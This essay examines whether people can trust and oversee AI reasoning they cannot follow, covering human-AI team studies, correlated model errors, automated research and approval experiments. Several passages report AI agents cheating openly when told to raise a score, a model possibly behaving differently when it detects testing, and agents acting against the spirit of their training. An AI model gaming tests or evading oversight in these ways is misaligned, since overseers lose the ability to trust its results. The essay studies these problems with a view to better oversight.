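People can't fully check most strategy and policy recommendations before they have to act on them. Suppose an AI system recommends a new pension system and predicts that it will leave people better off in 40 years. Economists can check its sums and sources, and they can see whether its predictions for next year come true. But they can't observe the same country both with and without the reform, and they can't test the main prediction until decades after the decision has been made.

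Forecasts are easier to score when there are many of them. If a forecaster gives 100 events a 70% chance each, about 70 should happen. An AI system that forecasts next month's events can build a useful record within a year, but one that forecasts events 30 years ahead can't. Skill at short-term forecasts is some evidence of skill at long-term ones, though long-term forecasts may depend on changes that never show up within a month.

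Even where experiments are possible, they can confirm that something works without revealing why, or when it will fail. Large trials in the 1990s showed that the drug clopidogrel helps prevent heart attacks and strokes. Later research found that a liver enzyme has to convert the drug into its active form, and that some people inherit a version of the enzyme that does this poorly. The trials had measured the average benefit correctly, but doctors needed to understand the mechanism to work out which patients were benefiting less.

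### How much a good record is worth

People disagree about whether reliability in tests can be enough reason to trust a system they can't follow. Those who think it can be enough often cite medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, while many treatments with convincing explanations turned out to be useless or harmful. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that doctors should therefore care more about whether careful tests have shown an AI system to be accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Durán and Formanek argue similarly in *Grounds for Trust* (2018) that people can be justified in believing the results of a computer simulation they can't follow if a reliable process produced them, as shown by evidence such as tests against observations and a history of success.

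Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* that when an error could damage someone's health or take away their freedom, developers should use models simple enough for people to read. Rudin points out that these are often just as accurate when the data consist of well-organised facts about each case. This is good advice for a program that assesses loan applications, but it helps much less with language models, because nobody knows how to build a simple one that can write software or prove theorems.

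*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a case that shows what worries the critics. In the 1990s, researchers trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One program learned that patients with asthma were at lower risk. This was true in the records because hospitals gave those patients especially intensive care. A hospital that used the program to decide whom to send home could have turned away people who badly needed treatment. The researchers noticed the problem only because the program expressed what it had learned as readable rules. They decided against using a more accurate neural network, which might have learned the same thing without anyone being able to see it.

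London could reply that a comparison with old records could not have revealed the problem, but a trial in which some hospitals followed the program's advice would have. That is right, but such a trial would have put patients at risk to discover something a doctor could see by reading one rule. A record of good results is therefore most convincing when the tests resemble how people will use the system and a failure during testing would do little harm.

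It also takes a great many tests to rule out rare failures. If a system has handled every test case correctly, a common rule of thumb gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with the results:

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 ÷ number of cases

After 300 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 cases without a failure, all similar to those the system will handle in use.

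Aspirin is the same drug that doctors prescribed a century ago, but developers replace AI models every few months, and a new model may not share its predecessor's strengths. A capable model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently in ordinary use. Neither problem affects a formal proof, because a computer checks every step, and the result doesn't depend on which model wrote the proof or what that model's goals were.

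## Whether a partner who reasons differently makes a better team

If a system's results pass every check, or it has a long enough record of success, people could hand the work over to it. In terms of performance, working with it is worthwhile only if a person and the system together do better than either would alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. A system that reasons differently from people may catch mistakes that a like-minded partner would repeat, but people may be unable to tell when it is right, which could make the team perform worse.

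### A team that answers yes-or-no questions

Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions correctly 90% of the time and a person does so 70% of the time. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the questions the AI gets wrong are no harder than usual for the person. Both are then right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of questions and both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.3 = 3%, and they disagree on the other 34%. When they agree, the team gives the answer they share. When they disagree, it has to choose, and q is the proportion of these choices it gets right:

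team score = 0.63 + 0.34q

A team that always chose correctly would score 97%, compared with 90% for the AI alone. The AI is right in 27 of every 34 disagreements, so a team that always sided with it would have a q of about 79% and score exactly 90%. To beat the AI, the team has to recognise some of the 7 cases where the person is right without overruling the AI too often in the other 27.

Now suppose the two tend to make the same mistakes. Each is right as often as before, but both are wrong on 8% of questions instead of 3%.

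| Out of 100 questions | Independent errors | Overlapping errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 63 | 68 |
| Only the AI right | 27 | 22 |
| Only the person right | 7 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 3 | 8 |
| Best possible team score | 97 | 92 |
| q needed to beat the AI alone | 79% | 92% |

When a person and an AI make different errors, the highest score their team could reach goes up, but the team benefits only if it picks the right answer when they disagree. That is harder when the person can't follow the AI's reasoning. With independent errors, a team that settles 90% of disagreements correctly scores 93.6%. If the AI's reasoning becomes so strange that the team settles only 75% correctly, it scores 88.5% and would do better to leave the person out. An AI whose errors overlap more with the person's would then make a better partner, provided the person could judge it well. A team with overlapping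 errors that settles 95% of disagreements correctly scores 90.8%.

The person's contribution also shrinks as the AI improves. If the AI were right 99% of the time and its errors were independent of the person's, the person could correct it on at most 0.7% of questions. The team would then have to settle nearly 98% of disagreements correctly to do better than the AI alone.

Teams can often notice their mistakes more easily in real work than on yes-or-no questions. If two partners both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they have given the same answer and have no disagreement to alert them. If two engineers both get the cost of a bridge wrong, their estimates will usually differ, so they know to check again.

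### What experiments on teams have found

Many researchers have measured how people do alone, how an AI does alone and how the two do together. To combine results from different tasks, they put them on a common scale called Hedges' g, which is roughly:

g = (team's average score − average score it is compared with) ÷ standard deviation

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 comparisons of human-AI teams with people and AI working alone, from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, teams did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). Teams beat both when the person was the stronger partner (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54).

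In more than 95% of these systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's suggestion, so the results depended heavily on how well people chose between their own answer and the AI's. One experiment tested this by using the same set-up on several tasks, with an AI that was equally accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI scored 73%, people 55% and the team 69%. In identifying birds in photographs, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

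The yes-or-no model allows a rough check of this. If errors were independent, people correctly settled about 86% of their disagreements with the AI about birds and about 60% of those about reviews. To beat the better partner, they needed about 61% on birds and 69% on reviews. Those targets are fairly close, so most of the difference between the two tasks came from how well people chose. Someone unsure about a bird can look at its beak again, but a fake review gives the reader much less to check.

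Most of the AI systems in that analysis could not generate text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 they had 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The pattern was the same. Teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, they did worse than the better of the two partners working alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors. Because the analysis covers only peer-reviewed experiments, it can include few, if any, of the strongest models of late 2026.

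In the 2024 analysis, the AI's explanations of its suggestions made no significant difference. In the newer one, explanations were associated with a larger improvement over people working alone. Persuasive explanations could produce that improvement just by getting people to defer to a stronger AI more often. To show that explanations help people recognise the AI's mistakes, researchers would have to compare how often people overrule it when it is wrong and when it is right.

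Dividing up the work looks more promising. In the newer analysis, teams did better by both measures when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned the parts in advance, too few to show whether doing so helps. Teams in that analysis were more successful at creating things than at choosing between options (g = 0.19 against −0.27), though the gain on creative tasks was not statistically significant by itself. Vaccaro and colleagues think this is because making something combines inspiration with routine work, which the partners can divide between them.

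A team that divides its work well may not need to follow the AI's reasoning at all. Suppose the AI's 90% average hides two kinds of question. On three quarters of them it is right 98% of the time, and on the rest only 66%. The person's 70% average comes from scoring 65% on the first kind and 85% on the second. Sending each question to whoever is better at that kind gives

(0.75 × 0.98) + (0.25 × 0.85) ≈ 95%

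without anyone having to settle a disagreement. The person needs to know where the AI is weak, which they can learn from its record. The method fails if the weak spots are hard to recognise in advance, or if they move whenever the developer releases a new model.

### Playing chess with a machine

Chess players tried working with computers long before language models existed. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess a month earlier without computers. In 2005, two American amateurs with three computers won an online tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines, finishing ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were much weaker players than the grandmasters, but they had a high q in the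 model's terms, because they were very good at making their programs examine a position more deeply and at deciding which one to trust.

The advantage of teaming up with a chess program lasted perhaps 15 or 20 years. Engines kept improving much faster than people, and during the 2010s it became hard to find positions in which a person's judgment improved on the engine's. Correspondence chess players may still use engines and have days to think about each move, but at the highest level nearly every game is now a draw. The advantage disappeared because the programs made fewer mistakes that a person could correct, without becoming any stranger.

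*Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024) studies what makes a strong chess engine a good partner for a weaker one, using forms of chess in which two partners play on the same side. In one, a coin toss decides which partner makes each move. In another, known as hand and brain, one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses where to move it. The researchers found that an engine designed to play the best possible moves was a poor partner because it took no account of what its partner would do next. Engines built to suit weaker partners did better in these games than a top engine based on AlphaZero, even though they were weaker at ordinary chess.

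For example, AlphaZero might give up its queen for a position that wins only if the next five moves are exactly right. If a weaker partner has to find two of those moves, a more ordinary move that keeps the queen is better. The weaker partners in these experiments were also engines, so the results do not show how well people would work with such a partner. They do show that a more skilled engine is not necessarily a better partner, and that developers can train an engine to be a better one.

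Making an AI a more suitable partner can make it less accurate. Suppose developers could make the 90% AI easier to follow by accepting a drop to 88%. If that raised q from 75% to 90%, the team's score would rise from 88.5% to about 93%, so the weaker AI would be the better partner. Now suppose the choice is between an unreadable AI that is right 99% of the time and a readable one that is right 97% of the time. A team using the readable AI would have to settle 99.7% of disagreements correctly just to match the unreadable one working alone. On performance alone, the case for building a more compatible partner is good while the AI still makes a fair number of mistakes, but it weakens as mistakes become rare. The case also remains good wherever the person has to take part, as the weaker engine did in these games.

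### When AI systems make the same mistakes

Developers can also pair one AI with another, which is cheaper than employing a person. This works well only if the two systems fail on different questions. Goel and colleagues studied whether they do in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). A simple version of their measure counts how often two systems are both right or both wrong, and compares this with what their accuracy alone would produce:

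similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

The person and AI with independent errors agree on 63% + 3% = 66% of questions, as chance predicts, so their similarity is 0. With overlapping errors they agree on 76%, which is 10 points above chance out of a possible 34, so their similarity is 0.10 ÷ 0.34 ≈ 0.29. Goel and colleagues' full measure also accounts for whether two models choose the same wrong answer and how confident they are in it.

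The researchers found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. They also had models mark one another's work. One judge, a version of Google's Gemma 2, marked about 8,700 answers from each of 38 models. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy. These models are now old, but the concern still applies because developers train their models on much of the same text, and increasingly on text that other models have written.

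A less accurate person can therefore be a useful second opinion. Suppose an AI makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers, and a second, equally accurate AI repeats 8 of them. The second AI can expose only the other 2. A person who is right 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent of the first AI's, would catch 7 of the 10. But the person would also dispute 27 correct answers, so the team would have to check 34 disagreements to find 7 mistakes. The second AI would raise only 4 disagreements, 2 of them over real mistakes. Whether the person is worth including depends on how serious a missed mistake is and how quickly the team can resolve a dispute.

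Shared mistakes are especially dangerous when people combine evidence from many sources. If three independent reviewers each miss a tenth of all errors, only one error in a thousand gets past all three. If they share the same blind spot, it could be one in ten. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry about this in safety research done by AI agents. The agents share weights, training methods and data, so the uncertainties in their findings are linked. Someone who treated the findings as independent could conclude that an unsafe system was safe, even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone and each piece of evidence was correct. Bowkis and colleagues add that human researchers share biases too, which is a reason to use both people and machines rather than rely on either alone.

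Combining people and AI helps only if the people keep thinking for themselves. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which 50 professional analysts used Claude to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. Each analyst faced five decisions, each with two defensible options, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent. The researchers randomly chose which option Claude would favour, without telling the analysts. The analysts followed Claude's preference on almost all the decisions. Later, about half of those surveyed said the final recommendation reflected their own ideas more than the AI's.

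Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't making a mistake by going along with Claude. But if 50 people who would have chosen differently on their own all choose what the AI favours, their judgments no longer provide 50 separate checks. An obvious precaution is to have people write down their own answer before they see the AI's, but that takes time and removes some of the convenience that made them want an assistant.

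### Judging research and doing it

AI research is one of the few fields where people work with the strongest current models every day and publish figures on the results. These differ sharply between tasks with a clear score and tasks without one.

Choosing which research to do has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research as well as people can. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing them in pairs. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher had, with strong confidence, rated one at least two points above the other. Researchers who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion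 agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5, the best of the models tested in August 2026, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models did about as well as guessing.

The test favors people because the "right" answer is whatever a researcher preferred. A model that was better than any researcher at predicting which projects would succeed would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The researchers' preferences were also an unreliable standard, since their first, individual preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score could also be off by about 10 percentage points in either direction. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and the models could not search the web, so neither had a fair chance to form a considered view.

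Baig and colleagues didn't test teams, but they recorded why researchers and models went wrong, and the reasons were different. Among researchers, 17% of disagreements arose because one of them had misread the proposal, and 9% because one didn't know about earlier work. A model could help with both. The models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Their probabilities also changed by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. A person could easily notice either habit. A team needs members who make different mistakes, as these do, and these mistakes are also fairly easy to explain.

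Agents did far better than people on problems that come with a score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and telling users what they want to hear, out of small models. All ten already had public tests. According to Anthropic, the agents found a remedy for each without making the models less capable, and the best remedies also worked on tests the agents had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the model's original safety score and a perfect one, while ideas from experienced researchers closed 20%. If a model started at 60 out of 100, the agents would raise its score to 94 and the researchers' ideas would raise it to 68.

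The agents reached that figure by repeatedly running experiments and building on what raised the score, so the comparison partly reflects how many attempts they could make. In an earlier project on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one, Anthropic ran nine agents for a total of 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour. The agents recovered 97% of the performance that the weaker labels had lost. Few research teams could try as many ideas at that price. But an employer deciding whom to ask for the next remedy would care about the result, not whether the comparison was fair.

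OpenAI's figures cover a wider range of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report on how often people had to step in, also found that high-level planning made up only a minimal share of what the agents wrote. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives newer figures for work that agents completed with no help:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
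|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents still needed help with, or failed at, most of the longer tasks, but their unaided success more than doubled in seven months. Some of this increase may reflect better choices about what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed over the period. The figures also don't measure how much the help mattered, since a researcher who interrupts an agent may rescue the task or just save the agent an hour.

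The agents' abilities are very uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). A team that knows this can give the monitoring to agents and keep its engineers on the inference code.

OpenAI's researchers disagree about how long they will have something to contribute. Those interviewed for the November report complained about the agents' research judgment and about "AI slop". They said that the ideas they had examined behind GPT-6 Astra came from people, but that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce important insights for the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying ahead of the agents in ideas.

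People can contribute judgment only if they understand what the agents have done, and many seem to struggle with this. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at the research organisation Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred sets of code changes described in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. When told to raise a score, the agents sometimes cheated openly, and nobody could easily predict when they would. These are only a few cases, but they are the most direct evidence from research work that hard-to-follow output makes a team less likely to pick the right answer.

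Other scientists check AI output rather casually. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (Eisty, 2026) analysed 527 accounts in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described a programming task they had done with AI. More than half had run the code to see whether it worked, but few had written automated tests or asked a colleague to review it. Less experienced programmers trusted the AI more than themselves, while experienced ones trusted themselves more. Their confidence that they had evaluated the code properly was unrelated to how they had evaluated it, but was related to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. People who are confident for such reasons can't be relied on to settle disagreements well.

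### The Bitter Lesson

Some people think human involvement in research will be a temporary stage, as it was in chess. They most often cite a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computing power have beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Computing power keeps getting cheaper, so methods that can use more of it keep improving. Human knowledge of a subject grows slowly, and building it in tends to make a system more complicated and less able to benefit from additional computing power.

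Sutton gives examples from several fields. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture how people understand the game, and were dismayed in 1997 when a machine that relied on massive search beat Kasparov. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems with built-in knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers discarded hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes. In each case, human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games, won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol.

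Sutton's essay is about what goes into a system. Applying it to human-AI teams means assuming that a person's advice on a particular problem is like the knowledge that researchers used to build in, useful for a while and then an obstacle. The experiments in which a person made a stronger AI's decisions worse fit that assumption, and so do the chess teams. The lesson also gives developers a reason not to insist on readable reasoning, since requiring a system to think in steps that people recognise builds in how people think. DeepSeek's researchers had much the same worry when they trained R1-Zero.

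One reply is that all of Sutton's examples have a clear score. A chess program wins or loses, and a speech recogniser gets the word right or wrong. Search and learning need such a score to pick out the best of many attempts. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that Sutton's lesson has held up remarkably well but asks which problems these methods don't suit and what people should do about them. The evidence from AI research fits this reply, since agents were far ahead on failures that public tests could measure, while researchers did better at judging proposals that no test could rank. TASTE is weak support, though, because it measured agreement with researchers and nobody carried out the proposals.

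Problems that depend on human judgment can also become problems that a computer can score. Experts once had to judge whether a mathematical proof was correct, and now a computer can check it. Researchers wrote tests that score deception in language models, and AI agents then became better than the researchers at fixing it. If people can make more of their work testable, there will be fewer problems where their judgment gives a team an advantage.

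But someone has to decide what the score should measure. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the measures researchers gave their agents often measured the wrong thing, and that the agents often misunderstood the point of the task. An agent can very quickly raise its score on a poor measure of honesty without making a model any more honest. To notice this, a person has to understand the resulting model's behavior well enough to see that it isn't what they wanted, but they don't have to be better than the agent at raising the score or able to follow every step it took.

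## Reasons to keep people involved that do not depend on performance

Even if AI systems learn to choose good measures for themselves, and adding a person to the team no longer improves the results, people might still want a part in the work. They might want to keep it safe, decide what it is for, be able to use the results, or understand things for themselves. AI reasoning that people can't follow strengthens some of these reasons and makes others harder to act on.

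### Being able to step in

Pachocki expects AI systems to do more and more of the research that produces their successors. He writes that the core challenge is to get there "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process". His concern, which doesn't depend on people being better researchers, is that nobody can reliably predict how a system will apply its values in situations unlike its training. In the attack on Hugging Face, for example, OpenAI's agents followed a rule against manipulating people but did other things that went against the spirit of their training. If such a system designed its successor, its faults could carry over, and someone outside the process would need to notice and stop it.

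As AI reasoning diverges from human reasoning, human involvement becomes more necessary, because less predictable systems have a greater need for an independent check. Involvement also becomes less effective. People can keep the authority to stop a project however strange the machine's reasoning becomes, but that authority is of little use if they can't tell when the project should be stopped.

People are already losing track of work they could understand. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* that OpenAI's agents now do three days' work for every day its human researchers do. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces anything beyond experts' understanding. They quote OpenAI researcher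 Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee says that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

### Approving without understanding

Developers often keep people involved by asking them to approve an AI system's actions in advance. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of this with 1,053 paid professionals using the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one of the agent's permission requests with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and fell to about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests.

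An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that the check would have allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. Anthropic was promoting the check as a replacement for human approval, and the testers had less to lose than they would have on their own projects. Even so, a professional could have recognised these commands as dangerous just by reading them.

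Subtler faults are harder to catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke one of the requirements. The participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, yet they failed to fix 43 of 71 such faults. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence in the code 4 or 5 out of 5.

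Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the faults and beginners 17%, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit what one regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

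Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call this habit "cognitive surrender". In one of their experiments, described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, 359 people worked on problems with an AI assistant. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. In another experiment, a small bonus and immediate feedback raised the share of wrong advice that people rejected from 20% to 42%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender*. Even with the bonus and feedback, people accepted more than half of the wrong advice.

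People who can't follow an AI's reasoning should often say so. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people admitted not knowing less often after seeing an AI's answer, even when the answer was wrong and the researchers rewarded accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so they could not tell whether people would react the same way to a more reliable AI.

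Everyone in these experiments was judging material that people can understand. Requiring a person to approve each step therefore gives little protection by itself, and it would give even less if the person couldn't follow the reasoning.

### Deciding what is worth doing

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of its requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. Most single commands are harmless, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. But users reviewing a plan are well placed to judge whether the agent is about to do what they wanted.

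Deciding what is worth understanding does not require people to be better than the AI at anything. *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) says that AI may help to find promising questions but does not by itself settle what mathematicians should regard as deep or worth understanding. An AI might learn to predict mathematicians' tastes better than they can themselves, but the decision would still be theirs, just as people get to choose their own dinner even if they often regret what they order.

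People can often choose well between options without understanding how they work. In the 1980s, many people supported a ban on the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although few could have explained the reactions involved. They knew that a thinner ozone layer meant more skin cancer. Likewise, an AI system could reach its proposals through very strange reasoning, and people could still choose between them by comparing their consequences.

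The choice becomes much harder if people lack the concepts to describe the consequences. Suppose an AI offers two plans for managing a forest, and one preserves a property that the AI can measure but people have no concept for. If the property matters because it keeps the rivers clean, the AI can say so and people can decide. But people have no basis for agreeing or disagreeing if the AI recommends preserving it for its own sake. They would also depend on the AI to decide which consequences to mention. The analysts in Anthropic's experiment nearly always followed Claude's preference, even though they could understand both options.

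A person and an AI can use the same words for different concepts. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2025) gives the example of someone who asks an AI to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The person imagines bold shapes and very little text, but the AI produces bright colours and cartoons. This mistake is easy to see on a poster, but the same kind of mistake about what "fair" means in a 40-year pension plan might stay hidden for decades.

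People's role in setting goals is therefore little weakened when an AI's methods differ from theirs. If its concepts differ too much from theirs, they still have just as much reason to choose the goals, but it is harder for them to know what they are choosing.

### Discoveries that nobody can interpret

In *The Legibility Problem*, the computational biologist Matthew Carter (2026) argues that "discoveries that cannot be interpreted cannot be deployed," because people run the laboratories, hospitals and regulators that turn a discovery into a treatment, a material or a policy. Like Horvitz and West, he expects AI systems that work together to develop conventions of their own. He fears that AI discoveries will go unused because no human institution can interpret the mass of output that contains them.

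One of Carter's own examples suggests that this is too strong. Millions of people have taken the diabetes drug metformin over more than 70 years, and scientists still don't fully understand how it works. Carter replies that metformin came from a long series of human experiments, from herbal medicine and chemical purification to animal studies and clinical trials. That history explains why doctors trust the drug, but as with aspirin, they trust it because there is evidence that it works. The same kinds of trials could test a drug that an AI designed for reasons nobody could follow.

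Doctors do need to know what a drug is, how much to give, who should take it and what harm it might do. A discovery is unusable unless someone can turn it into instructions and a test, but people can often do that without following the reasoning behind it. Carter accepts that legibility is a matter of degree, and that nobody yet knows how much people will need to understand to act on what AI discovers.

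His argument is more convincing when there are too many discoveries to test. If an AI proposed 10,000 drugs and hospitals could test 20 a year, testing them all would take 500 years. Someone would have to choose which to test first, and it would help to have reasons people could understand for expecting a particular drug to work. Understanding also matters when people must adapt a discovery to new cases, as doctors found when clopidogrel failed to help some patients.

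The further AI reasoning diverges from human reasoning, the stronger this reason becomes, as long as people run the institutions that put discoveries to use. If AI systems also ran the laboratories and factories, they could use one another's discoveries without explaining them to anyone. Safety and purpose would then be the remaining reasons for people to insist on an explanation.

### Understanding for its own sake

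The mathematician William Thurston, in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), argues that mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics and think more clearly about it, not by meeting "some abstract production quota of definitions, theorems and proofs". His example is the four-colour theorem (four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match). When Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a massive computer calculation, many mathematicians were unhappy. Thurston thinks few of them doubted the result, and he attributes their reaction to "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof".

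Thurston also explains why a formal proof can leave that desire unsatisfied. A derivative, which measures how fast a quantity changes, can be the slope of a curve, the speed of a moving object or the best straight-line approximation to a curve near a point. Mathematicians find all these ways of thinking useful, but the differences between them begin to disappear once they are written as formal definitions. The original proof of the Riemann hypothesis came only as a formal proof. Srivastava (2026), in *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, responds to such results much as Thurston did to the four-colour theorem, by describing mathematics as a search for truth that people understand.

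If understanding is valuable in itself, people have more to do when AI reasoning diverges from theirs, because every result they can't follow is something new to understand. The divergence also makes that work harder, and some of it could be impossible if the AI uses a concept that can't be translated into human terms.

This reason justifies human study, but it doesn't justify a human role in every project. People still enjoy chess although programs play it better, but that is no reason for a person to help a program choose its moves. Similarly, mathematicians could let an AI prove a theorem and then spend years working out why it is true. The philosopher Brandon Boesch, whose view Carter describes, expects human curiosity to survive even if AI becomes far better at science, with people pursuing a "parallel track". If involving people in the AI's research would delay a treatment, a patient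 waiting for it would have little reason to want them involved.

Not all mathematicians share Thurston's priorities. *As Thurston Says* contrasts his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe their practice very differently. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article prompted Thurston's essay, replied in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that understanding comes on many levels. They thought a mathematician of Thurston's exceptional ability might manage with informal explanations that would not be enough for others.

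Someone would also have to pay to keep people involved. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) reports that the mathematician Timothy Gowers wants a good explanation of why society should keep a large pool of human experts once proving theorems is no longer their work. He fears that people who would have carried on the tradition will no longer want to. One practical reason to keep such experts is that people who study a field for its own sake can help others when a strange result appears, as specialists did with the Aaronson-Ambainis proof.

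### Slowing down until people can follow

Developers could wait to build or release new systems until people understand the ones they have. Delay usually does less harm than losing control of a system, because people can still get most of the benefits later. Pachocki believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers share safety standards.

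Bodkin and colleagues propose a way to decide when to stop. Independent auditors would pick a piece of AI research and question the people responsible for it, who would have to explain its design, behaviour and results without help from AI. If they couldn't, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until they could. The auditors would need to examine only a sample:

chance of finding a failure = 1 − (1 − failure rate)^(number of audits)

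If people could not explain a quarter of the work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one piece they could not explain. If they could not explain 5% of it, auditors would need 90 random audits for the same chance.

The audits would mainly catch people who had stopped keeping up. They would not require anyone to explain a model's inner workings beyond what the industry already knows, so a team could pass without knowing why its model behaves as it does. Bodkin and colleagues know of no published safety regime for advanced AI that makes developers show this kind of understanding before they continue.

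The main drawback of slowing down is that people get treatments and other benefits later. It could also leave them without defences against dangerous uses of other AI systems. Pachocki says the need for such defences is the strongest argument for building smarter models quickly. And if people can never understand some concepts, waiting until they do would mean waiting forever.

### Delegating only what people can check

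A more selective rule would let AI systems reason in any way as long as people could check the results. This already works very well for mathematics. People would get many of the benefits of AI reasoning that differs from their own without having to trust the system.

The rule would exclude much of the work people most want help with, such as long-term strategy and public policy. It also depends on how good the checks are, since they can miss hidden faults like those Dissanayake and colleagues studied.

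### Building AI systems to explain

Carter rejects slowing down and proposes a "translation layer" between AI and human science. Some AI systems would specialise in explaining discoveries instead of making them, and people would have new places to store, question and compare the findings. Researchers would also study how communities of AI scientists change, to see where their ideas diverge from human ones. If this worked, AI systems could keep reasoning in unfamiliar ways while people learned enough to supervise the work, set its purposes and use its results.

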